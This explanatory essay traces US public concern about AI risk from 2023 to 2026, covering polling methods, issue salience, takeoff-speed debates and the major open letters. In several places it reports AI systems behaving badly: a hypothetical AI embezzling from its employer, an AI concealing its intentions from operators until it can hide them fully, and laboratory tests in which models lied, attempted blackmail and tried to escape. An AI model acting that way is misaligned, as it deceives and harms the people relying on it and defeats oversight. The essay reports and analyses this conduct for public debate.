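# Public concern about AI risk and its political weight, 2023 to 2026

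## Worrying about an issue and voting on it

By 2026 most Americans worried about artificial intelligence (AI), but hardly any called it the country's most important problem. In late September 2026, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These figures come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 people by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. In July, the polling company Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answered in their own words, and Gallup sorted the answers into categories. From January to July, the share of people whose answers fell in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology",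 was below 0.5% in every month except April, when it reached 1%.

The two polls are not fully comparable. Gallup has no category for AI itself, so someone who said that AI would take people's jobs may have been counted under unemployment, though that whole category stood at only 1% in July. The difference in dates is a bigger problem. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models called for a slowdown in September. That news may have raised the AP-NORC figures, but it came too late to affect Gallup's July figures.

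The gap bears on an old argument about how AI will develop. In a gradual takeoff (called slow takeoff in older texts), AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it over years. People would see jobs disappear and systems fail along the way. They might also see a warning shot, an AI failure serious and visible enough to alert them to greater dangers without itself being a global catastrophe. And they would get to vote. Americans elect the whole House of Representatives every two years, so a four-year takeoff would give them two chances to replace it. If the same change took days, public opinion would have little effect, because no legislature could hold a hearing in time and most people would hear about the change after it was over. Some AI safety strategists expected that a public with years to react would force governments to act. For that to happen, worry has to reach politicians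 in a form they respond to, and it may not.

### Four links in a chain

Worry about AI leads to an election result in four steps. Concern is what people say when asked directly whether AI worries them. Policy support is what they say when asked whether they favour a given rule for AI. Salience is how much the issue matters to a person compared with other issues, especially when voting. Electoral effect is a change in who votes, or for whom, that would not have happened without the issue. Salience is relative. As the political science website Good Authority (2024) explains, people have limited time and attention, so a voter who starts to care more about one issue may care less about others. Concern is not limited in this way, since a person can worry about many issues at once.

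Changing the clocks twice a year is an everyday example of an issue people can care about without voting on it. Morris's *64% of Americans want to stop changing the clocks* reported YouGov polling in which only 16% wanted to keep the current system, and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted to end it. A father who dreads the week in March when his children will not sleep might tell a pollster that the practice should stop, but never ask a candidate for Congress about it or change his vote over it. Gallup's long list of national problems doesn't include the subject. In 2022 the Senate approved a bill to make daylight saving time permanent, but according to AP-NORC's *Few people support the daylight saving time system* (2025) it did not advance in the House. Low salience is probably not the only reason, since people who agree on ending the switch disagree about which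 time to keep.

The record on nuclear war suggests that most people take little political action on an issue even when they think their lives are at stake. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes at about one in three. Nationally, some 70% rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, and 77% favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear arms. Yet most people did not write letters, join organisations or sign petitions about it. Fiske found no evidence that people expected their actions to have consequences, and she added that most people do little in politics beyond voting. Her review covers activism but has little on vote choice, so it leaves open whether support for a freeze affected how people voted.

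In September 2026, 39% of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Many of that 39% could care a great deal about AI without it affecting how they voted, because they had no party to vote for on the issue.

### Measuring worry and support

Pollsters measure concern and policy support mostly with closed questions, which give people a list of answers to choose from, rather than open questions, which let people answer in their own words. One common closed form is the agree/disagree item, which asks whether people agree with a statement such as "the government should regulate AI". Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* warns that some people tend to agree with such statements regardless of content, especially people with less education and information, or when an interviewer is present.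 Agree/disagree items therefore tend to overstate support for whatever the statement proposes. Pew prefers to have people choose between two opposing statements.

Questions about support for a policy also often leave out its drawbacks. In January 2003, 68% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. Support fell to 43% when the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A question about mandatory AI safety tests that leaves out delays, expense and competition from China resembles the first Iraq question. The answer options also affect the results. The 64% support for ending clock changes looks weaker beside another poll, reported in MPR News' *How Americans feel about changing the clocks* (2025), in which 47% opposed the current system and 40% were neutral.

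Some people may have no opinion on an issue until a pollster asks for one. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this concern in the 1960s, using interviews in which researchers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions over four years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered at random. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, the answers fitted a model in which everyone either had a fixed view or answered at random. Converse estimated that under 20% of the electorate had real opinions on that question. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reanalysis of the same interviews, rejected the idea that only 20 to 30% of Americans held true attitudes, arguing in part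 that people who have an attitude can still give different answers over time.

Random answers pull the result of a yes-or-no question towards 50%, so the more lopsided the result, the fewer people can have answered at random. If 80% of a sample says yes, at most 40% can have answered at random, and only if everyone else meant yes (half of 40, plus 60, makes 80). Random answering therefore cannot produce a large majority for regulating AI, although a habit of agreeing can inflate one. Converse's finding casts more doubt on the assumption that people in the majority would notice if a politician ignored them.

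### Measuring what comes first

The usual measure of salience is the most-important-problem question, which asks people to name the country's biggest problem, often in their own words. Its great advantage over questions about worry is that it makes people choose. But in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, a 2003 working paper published in revised form in 2005, Wlezien argued that the question confuses the importance of an issue with the degree to which it is a problem. An issue is important to the extent that it affects how a person judges politicians, and it is a problem to the extent that the person is not getting what they want. If importance and the size of the problem are each scored from 0 to 1, the issue a person names is the one for which the product of the two scores is highest.

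Suppose schools matter a lot to a voter (I = 0.9) and she thinks they are in middling shape (P = 0.5). Multiplying the two gives schools a score of 0.45. Fuel prices matter less to her (I = 0.5), but she thinks they are as bad as they could be (P = 1), so they score 0.5 and she names fuel prices. If everyone gave only one answer, an issue that every voter ranked second would get 0%. Gallup accepts more than one answer, and its July responses added up to 133%, so some second choices are counted.

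Mentions of an issue also depend on how serious other problems are. Wlezien compared the yearly answers from 1973 to 2000 with two indicators: the state of the economy, and Americans' dislike of Russia as a stand-in for foreign threats. Together these accounted for about 68% of the variation in mentions of problems that were neither economic nor foreign, a group that would include most mentions of AI. The exact percentage deserves little weight because the analysis uses only 28 yearly observations and two rough indicators, but the crowding-out effect is plausible. In July 2026 the other answers included poor leadership (28%), immigration (12%), inflation (11%) and the economy in general (11%). If such problems crowd out mentions of AI, it could move up the list in a later month just because prices had stopped rising.

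*Distinguishing between most important problems and issues* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that people give strikingly similar answers whether they are asked about the most important "problem" or "issue", so this rewording does not help much. *Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns, 2010) found signs that some respondents in the 2005 British campaign named whatever topped the national agenda, whether or not it mattered most to them personally.

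Larger changes in wording affect the answers more. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 906 people to different versions of the question. Only 1% of those asked the traditional version named global warming or the environment. When people were asked to name the most serious problem the whole world would face in the future if nobody acted to stop it, 25% did, making it the most common answer. Severe harm from advanced AI is also a worldwide and mostly future danger, so a question about "this country today" probably understates how seriously people take it. That question may still predict votes better, since people choose a government for their own country and more or less for the present.

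Closed questions have the opposite fault. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When people answered in their own words, 35% named the economy; when it was one of five options, 58% chose it. The share who gave an answer that was not on the list fell from 43% to 8%. AI may therefore be missing from the results simply because it wasn't on the list. Low numbers are normal for open questions, but half a percent is still low. In the surveys behind WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, only 6.1 to 7.5% of respondents used the most common term, "inflation".

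Pollsters can instead ask people to rate the importance of each issue separately. Good Authority notes that a respondent can call every issue very important, and Wlezien thought such ratings gave almost no basis for telling issues apart. The eight in ten who want AI under human control were answering a question of this type, and about as many gave the same answer about protecting workers. Ratings also predict behaviour poorly. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) used American election surveys from 1979 and 1980 to test whether the issues people rated as more important had more influence on their choice of candidate, and found no sign that they did.

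### Exit polls and votes

In an exit poll, researchers ask people who have just voted how they voted and why. The poll covers actual voters but misses people who stayed home, and respondents usually have to choose from a fixed list of reasons. It also depends on people knowing their own reasons. A lifelong Democrat may sincerely choose AI from the list but would have voted Democratic anyway, so the issue was salient to them without affecting their vote. To measure the electoral effect, a researcher needs to estimate how the same people would have voted had AI never come up, which cannot be inferred from the winner's views on AI.

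Ballot measures let voters decide on a policy separately from choosing candidates. Measures that poll well can still fail. Before Maine voted in 2016 on background checks for private gun sales, polls showed support, according to TIME, and the gun control group Everytown for Gun Safety spent more than $5 million on the campaign. Voters rejected the measure by 52% to 48%, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun-control initiatives pass in West Coast states. Why not in Maine?* reported. A ballot measure tests policy support more strictly than a poll does. But because nobody has to give up a preferred candidate to vote yes, a large yes vote can overstate how much the issue would count in an ordinary election.

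Guns are another example of how misleading a low ranking can be. In July 2026 guns and gun control were below half a percent on Gallup's list, the same as technology, yet few people would call guns a minor issue in American elections. Good Authority attributes the failure of popular gun control bills to small groups of voters who care intensely and vote accordingly. Political scientists call such groups issue publics. Their members also give money, protest and write to officials, which can change policy without changing many votes. An issue can therefore score near zero and still carry real political weight if it has an organised group of this kind.

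### Events from 2023 to 2026

- March 22, 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- May 30, 2023: The Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that leaders of major AI companies have signed.
- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models.
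- July 1, 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks.
- October 22, 2025: The Future of Life Institute publishes a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.
- September 2026: Leaders of frontier AI companies call for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.
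- November 3, 2026: The United States holds its midterm elections.

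## What gradual-takeoff strategists expected the public to do

Gradual-takeoff strategists expected AI to improve slowly enough that people would see its effects and failures years before it became uncontrollable. What people saw would alarm them, and they would demand that governments act. Governments would then force AI companies to be careful before any company built a system that could take control away from people.

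Suppose auditors catch an AI system embezzling from the company whose accounts it runs. The story leads the news for a week, voters ask candidates about it at town halls, and Congress passes a law requiring outside tests of new models before release. The law comes in time if all this happens before AI can resist being shut down.

No strategist seems to have defended all four steps. Most argued for one or two, and some were thinking of researchers or officials rather than voters. This matters because all four steps together are less likely than any one of them. Someone who gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would give all four only a 24% chance.

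### Gradual progress and visible failures

The best-known case for the first step is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. He expected someone to build a slightly worse version of AGI first, because it would be easier to build, and he expected that version to already transform the economy and the military. Under his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four years before it ever doubles in one. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which everyone would notice.

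Christiano wrote that by the time extremely powerful AI arrives, "probably everyone is already freaking out". He made the remark in a parenthesis, and the public was not his main subject. He thought policymakers would have time to understand AI and respond to it, though only a few years, and he warned that people could easily fail to use that time unless they prepared in advance. Other researchers doubted that economic growth was the right thing to watch, because people could lose the ability to change course well before the most visible sign of AI's impact appeared in the statistics.

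In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, guessed very roughly that there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those already worried about it. His main reason was that AI systems would probably fail in lesser ways before they failed in ways that could kill everyone, and that researchers, warned by these failures, would fix the underlying problem instead of patching the system and releasing it again. He gave the example of fairness, which researchers studied extensively once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Companies kept using the systems, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

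The public hardly appears in this account. Shah based his 90% estimate on researchers learning from mistakes and on institutions not wanting to cause their own extinction, not on what voters would do. He admitted that several people would disagree with him about the patching. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) lists him and Christiano among five relatively optimistic researchers whom AI Impacts interviewed.

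Some time after the language model GPT-3 came out in 2020, one safety researcher put rough odds on different kinds of early AI failure. The estimates assumed that AI improved without sudden jumps and that nobody had solved the safety problem by the time capable systems were doing much of the work. The researcher gave a 95% chance of minor harm, mostly to the developer's reputation, and a 90% chance of something comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement. Major damage that would be huge news got 60%, and a failed attempt to take over the world got 20%. These are one person's guesses, but they weaken the argument that early failures would alarm the public, because the most likely failures are also the ones people would most easily forget.

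### From alarm to action

In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them, an error he called sleepwalk bias. One of his examples was the fear that the Y2K bug would make computers fail on January 1, 2000, because they stored years as two digits. He thought the bias arose because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and because forecasters often confuse what will happen with what would happen if nobody acted.

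Schubert meant this as one consideration among several, and he accepted that societies do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster. Critics cited climate change and the collapse of major fisheries, where early warnings did not prevent the damage. Because examples can support either view, showing that forecasters are too pessimistic on average would require a representative sample of past warnings, which nobody in the debate had.

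Schubert's later argument about AI was more specific. In 2022 the researcher Marius Hobbhahn imagined a future in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert found this implausible because people understand oil spills, and one spill does not make them expect many more. He expected a much stronger reaction to a deadly AI incident because it would involve a new and poorly understood technology that was getting more powerful every year.

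Public unease has slowed technologies before, including nuclear power and, in Europe, genetically modified crops. Most opponents did not need to believe that humanity might die out. Fear of losing work could also slow AI, although voters who want to protect jobs may be satisfied with limits on how employers use AI and care little about how powerful companies make their models.

The researcher Matthew Barnett took the optimistic view furthest. In late 2023, soon after President Biden issued an executive order on AI, he criticised what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, the idea that society would ignore the danger until it was too late unless a small group of safety researchers stepped in. He pointed to the order, a British summit on AI safety, congressional hearings, heavy media coverage and that year's open letters, all of which had come while AI was still fairly harmless.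 He expected governments to adopt broad safety rules as powerful systems spread, and to tighten them as popular fear of losing control grew.

Barnett also estimated a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. For example, an inspector might run a model through simulated situations or use a second AI system as a lie detector. Because he thought regulation would come anyway, Barnett worried more about hasty and badly designed rules, and he preferred careful policy work to broad public campaigning.

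Barnett's evidence showed more clearly that officials and scientists were paying attention than that voters were. A president can sign an executive order without public pressure, and the next president can revoke it with little political damage, as Donald Trump did in January 2025. Barnett did not claim that AI would decide elections, but popular fear could make the rules stricter only if it put some pressure on politicians.

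Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, saw the expected public reaction as a reason to wait before pausing AI development. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that political momentum for strong measures would be much greater once there was clear evidence of what AI could do. He also argued that a pause would be more valuable then, because once AI can speed up its own development, having six months instead of two to make a system safe could matter enormously. In his view, an early pause would use up political support and, if voluntary, would give an advantage to the companies least worried about the risk. He therefore supported the 2023 statement on extinction risk but not the letter calling for a six-month pause.

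Similar reasoning was useful to companies. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presented the strongest case its authors could find for OpenAI's strategy, without endorsing it. It includes the argument that a slow takeoff gives society time to work out a response, and to coordinate once the danger is clearer. On this view, building powerful AI early and gradually can be the cautious choice. Both Shulman's delay and OpenAI's strategy look much worse if the public and governments don't respond at that point.

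### Reasons to expect a shrug

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, long doubted there would be much for the public to react to. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a scenario with no role for voters, in which a small team in a basement builds an AI that can reprogram itself and the AI then improves within weeks or hours.

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on fire alarms is a harder problem for gradualists, because its argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, because everyone knows that the others have heard it too. Yudkowsky argued that no event would let people respond to AGI in the same way. Some leading scientists had said they would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it with existing tools, or when their work stopped feeling difficult. He thought it might already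 be very late by then, and that anyone who called for drastic action sooner would risk embarrassment.

Opinion polls may partly work as an alarm, because they show worried people that most others are worried too, but they don't signal that it is time to act.

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay directly in 2021. He expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until AI suddenly killed everyone. An AI that could hide most but not all of its intentions from its operators would have a reason to behave well until it could hide the rest. The operators might take its good behaviour as a sign of success. If so, the most dangerous systems would produce the fewest visible failures, and Shah's lesser failures would come from other systems or not at all.

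He also objected that Christiano imagined other people reacting the way an AI safety researcher would. He noted that people were frightened during the Covid-19 pandemic, yet regulators kept moving slowly, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once their own supplies were mostly secure.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in August 2025, in a piece for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Will there be warning shots?* argued that plenty of warnings had already come and that people had shrugged them off. In laboratory tests, AI systems had lied, attempted blackmail and tried to escape from the computers they ran on. Outside the laboratory, chatbots had fed some users' delusions. Each sign was easy to dismiss because the test was artificial or the behaviour was rare, and by the time a slightly worse one appeared, people would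 be used to it. Yudkowsky and Soares did not expect the evidence to become clear in proportion to the danger, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

People can get used to things that would once have shocked them. Police forces have used drones to drop tear gas, and the outrage stayed local and faded. Ukrainian forces have since captured a position using only unmanned machines, and the press covered it as defence news. If armed robots appear on city streets after several more steps like these, many people may see them as only a little worse than what they already know.

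A sudden incident would avoid this problem, but it would still have to affect ordinary life. In 2015 a cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little impression on most people abroad. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the southeastern United States, did no physical damage, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. The public would also have to know that AI was responsible. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, so it could be very hard to prove that someone had used AI to design a new virus.

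Even an unmistakable AI disaster could lead to the wrong policy. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a system weak enough for people to stop is not the kind that could kill everyone, so the public might draw a lesson about a different danger. After an AI-assisted biological attack, companies could say that the real danger was terrorists and that the country needed better AI to defend itself. Officials alarmed by how powerful AI could be may also decide that the threat is China getting it first, and speed up development as a result.

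The site's main example of failure to act on a warning is the handling of research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Experts could not rule out that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic, and few scientists do this work, so banning the riskiest kinds would have disrupted little. Yet as of August 2025, such research continued largely without restriction around the world.

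The pandemic is mixed evidence, however. In early 2020 public attitudes changed within weeks, and governments closed schools and businesses at huge cost. The visible danger created demand for action, but it did not lead governments to remove a possible cause of the pandemic or prepare well for the next one. Shulman, who expected political momentum to grow, was just as critical of how governments handled Covid. He told 80,000 Hours that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had blocked other organisations' tests while its own test was faulty and late, and that governments had spent far too little on getting vaccines quickly. He thought trustworthy AI advisers could prevent many such mistakes. But a gradual takeoff might require good decisions before such advisers exist, or before politicians trust them.

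Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a minor disaster, or even their own book, might turn people against AI. They also pointed out that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Because a shock can advance whatever plan is ready, they wanted governments to prepare restrictions on superintelligence at once rather than wait for a disaster to prompt them.

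### Concern without a disaster

Another argument, from 2026, holds that governments may act without a catastrophe. Concern had been growing for more than 15 years, and had grown faster since the start of 2026. Job losses could turn people against AI even if no system ever escaped control. Smaller incidents and public statements could draw attention to the danger, and people often get angry about far less serious problems.

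The new part of the argument is about politicians' own safety. With most dangers, a government can wait for a disaster and then respond, because the disaster will not kill the people in charge, but a single AI failure might. Politicians who understood this would treat AI like a possible war with a rival power. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted to abolish them.

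The nuclear example supports the claim that leaders can recognise a danger in advance, but gives less reason to expect them to prevent it. The United States responded to the idea of an atomic bomb by building one, and it never agreed with the Soviet Union on terms for eliminating the weapons. Fear for their own lives might likewise lead politicians either to restrain AI or to race to build it. Frightened officials could also act without pressure from voters, so a new safety law would not show that public pressure had worked.

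### Forecasts of AI's place among national problems

Few strategists said how many voters would come to treat AI as a priority, but forecasters did, because they could predict the results of Gallup's most-important-problem question. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) described a survey that collected predictions from 421 people between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025. For public attention, respondents predicted the share of answers in Gallup's technology category, averaged over the four most recent months of polling at the end of 2025.

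In December 2024, traders on the prediction market Manifold were betting on the same question. The odds in Mantic's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement...* were 49% that the figure would be 1% or lower and 18% that it would be above 5%, including 8% that it would be above 10%. Traders therefore expected little change, with some chance of a sudden jump.

Forecasters answering *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement...* on the prediction site Metaculus estimated 1.15%. A group of ten connected to a Harvard student organisation on AI safety gave a similar estimate of 1.24% on the site in February 2025.

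People could expect AI to improve quickly without expecting the public to notice. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reported that survey respondents expected AI to close most of the gap in 2025 with the best human performance on a test of AI research engineering.

Forecasts for later years were much higher. In August 2025, 136 forecasters expected 19.3% of Americans to name AI or technology in January 2028, according to Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI...* (2025). By July 2026, 96 forecasters expected 11.7%. The change in who was forecasting may explain some of the drop. But the reasons listed with the newer estimate included that the category had not reached even 0.5% after three years of rapid AI progress, and that much bigger issues scored fairly low.

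Even for the lower forecast to come true, AI's share would have to grow more than twentyfold within 18 months, reaching the level at which immigration and inflation stood on Gallup's list in July 2026. The forecasters may have been averaging a likely small number with a small chance of a very large one, as the Manifold traders did, so 11.7% does not mean that most of them expected AI to rank beside inflation.

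Predictions about what the public would want were less precise. After the 2024 elections, one participant in these debates expected between 10 and 50% of people to want AI banned whatever the consequences. The same person predicted that Republicans would come to favour faster development and Democrats would take up AI safety. If that happened, concern could grow with little effect on votes, because most worried people would already belong to the party that agreed with them.

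### Four checkable claims

The argument about the public can be broken into four claims that polls, elections and laws can test.

| Claim | What would support it | Who expected it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern becomes widespread | Most people say AI worries them when asked directly | Christiano, in passing; Barnett; Schubert, after a serious incident |
| Support for rules becomes a majority | Most people favour particular limits on AI, even when the question mentions the costs | Nobody named here in so many words; Barnett came closest |
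| AI rises among voters' priorities | More people name AI as the country's main problem, or choose candidates because of it | Forecasters on Metaculus, for 2028 |
| Officials act because of public concern | Officials impose limits that they would not have imposed without pressure from the public | Barnett, in part; Shulman, in part |

Shah is missing from the table because he relied on researchers. Shulman expected political momentum but did not say whether it would come from voters or from officials who had seen the evidence themselves. Barnett predicted that governments would act and that popular fear would grow, and he thought expert advice would also matter. Neither predicted that AI would become a leading election issue. A low rank on Gallup's list would therefore count more against the full four-step argument than against the views of any of these three men.

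The critics can accept the first two claims. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly object to the last one, because they doubt that alarm produces the right policy. A country where 80% of people feared AI and companies carried on as before would fit their view. The last claim is also the hardest to check, because scientists, company lobbyists or security agencies may have done more than the public to get a law passed after concern rose. Better evidence would be officials changing their position after hearing from voters, or backing a rule that their donors opposed.

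The years from 2023 to 2026 are only a limited test of these expectations. World output was nowhere near doubling in four years, so by Christiano's measure a slow takeoff had not yet begun, and defenders of the gradual-takeoff argument can say that the strongest public reaction is still to come. They can't say this indefinitely, because the argument requires officials to act before the most dangerous systems exist.

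## Open letters and public statements, 2023 to 2025

In late 2023, Barnett argued that society was paying attention to AI, citing that year's open letters as part of his evidence. Two of those letters and a third text, from October 2025, became the best-known public warnings about AI risk. Pollsters asked ordinary people about the same or similar requests, so readers can compare what prominent people signed with what the public said.

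### The pause letter, March 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Companies could keep selling their existing systems and continue other research. During the pause, they would write common safety rules, and outside experts would check compliance.

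The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories first saw the text when they were asked to sign. More than 1,000 technology leaders, including Elon Musk, signed at the start, and the total had reached 31,810 by August 2026. Some early signatures were false because the letter leaked before its planned release and people maliciously added others' names.

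People declined to sign for different reasons. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with the letter's premise. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought it lacked technical detail about what to pause. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too little and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalled in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he had considered the letter deeply flawed but had been glad it existed. By 2025 he regretted that, because opponents had spent two years using the letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if all of them wanted an immediate pause.

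Other critics said the letter distracted from harm that AI was already doing. The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who objected that the letter added to the hype about AI. They wanted regulators to address the exploitation of workers, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about both kinds of harm and had supported the European Union's AI Act, among other measures. That answers the charge of indifference, but legislators who spend time on one kind of harm may still have less for the other.

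The letter was also vague, since there was no agreed way to tell whether a model was "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute suggested measuring the total computation used to train a model. This was practical, and Biden's executive order later used a computing threshold to decide which models companies had to report. The institute's reply to worries about China was weaker. It said that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but also admitted that the work it wanted done would take longer than that.

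None of the major AI companies heeded the call for a pause, as CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* noted in 2025, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk was quietly founding his own AI company when the letter came out. In May 2023, seven weeks after the letter, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. The institute pointed to other signs of momentum in the week of the letter: an advocacy group asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt its framework on AI ethics.

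In a YouGov (2023) poll of 20,810 US adults on April 3, 41% strongly supported a pause, 28% somewhat supported it and 13% opposed it. YouGov had told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause, and quoted the leaders' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". To check whether this one-sided wording had swayed people, YouGov randomly gave 1,000 citizens one of three versions of the question the following week. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran its own version, telling people that other technology leaders disagreed and letting them answer that they were neutral. AI Impacts also lists a later question about a legally binding pause from the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI rules.

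| Poll (2023) | What the question described | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 3 | A pause, with the leaders' fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, April 7 to 11 | The same | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, April 7 to 11 | A pause, with no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, April 7 to 11 | A pause, with the leaders' fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | A pause, with leaders on both sides | 51% | 25% |
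| AI Policy Institute | A "legally enforced" pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more in every version. The second poll covered citizens rather than all adults, and only about 330 people saw each version, so each of its figures could be off by about five points. The drop from 69% to 61% on identical wording might therefore reflect the different population or sampling error, or it might mean that enthusiasm cooled as the news faded. The small differences between YouGov's three versions are also weak evidence about the effect of wording.

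### The extinction statement, May 2023

The Center for AI Safety published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on May 30. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. It proposed no law and set no deadline. The center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe dangers, and that the statement was meant to show them how many experts shared that concern.

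More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement when it came out (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, also signed, and the full list includes Bill Gates, professors at Chinese universities and a Democratic congressman. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says staff verified signatories by email or personal contact, which avoided the false names that had embarrassed the organizers of the pause letter. Meta's leaders did not sign. LeCun wrote that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet.

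Some critics suspected the company heads of self-interest. Warning that your product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is, and a large company can afford strict safety rules more easily than a new competitor can. The statement committed its signatories to nothing, and the same three men signed neither the pause letter nor the 2025 statement, both of which would have restricted their companies. That pattern fits the suspicion, but it also fits the Future of Life Institute's more charitable view that the companies would like to pause and are afraid of being overtaken. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if necessary. The suspicion hardly applies to Hinton, who had left Google earlier that month so that he could speak freely about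 the danger.

In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, answered the charge of distraction. He said governments and companies should deal with immediate problems such as misinformation and misuse while preparing for worse ones, since the public had not been thinking about pandemics before Covid-19 either.

By early November Biden had issued his executive order and Britain had held its summit. Neither limited how powerful a model companies could train. Officials were already working on AI before the statement came out, so the timing alone does not show that the statement caused either.

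Several pollsters then quoted the statement word for word and asked people whether they agreed. On June 2 and 3, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 US adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed. In July, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute (2023), and 70% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024). An international UK government survey found agreement ranging from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea.

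Age may explain part of the gap between the students and the voters, because Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24. Ignorance of AI probably doesn't explain the high figures, since Harvard students who had taken a class on AI agreed more often than those who hadn't. Still, people who tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out would raise all of these numbers. Respondents may also interpret "alongside" differently, some as meaning that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war and others as meaning only that governments should add AI to the list.

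In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) asked a new sample to explain why they agreed or disagreed with the statement. Among those who disagreed, 36% said that other problems mattered more, and many of them named climate change. Another 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. Many of those who disagreed were ranking AI against other problems, which most questions about AI do not require. Some still wanted AI monitored, so disagreeing with the statement did not always mean opposing safety rules.

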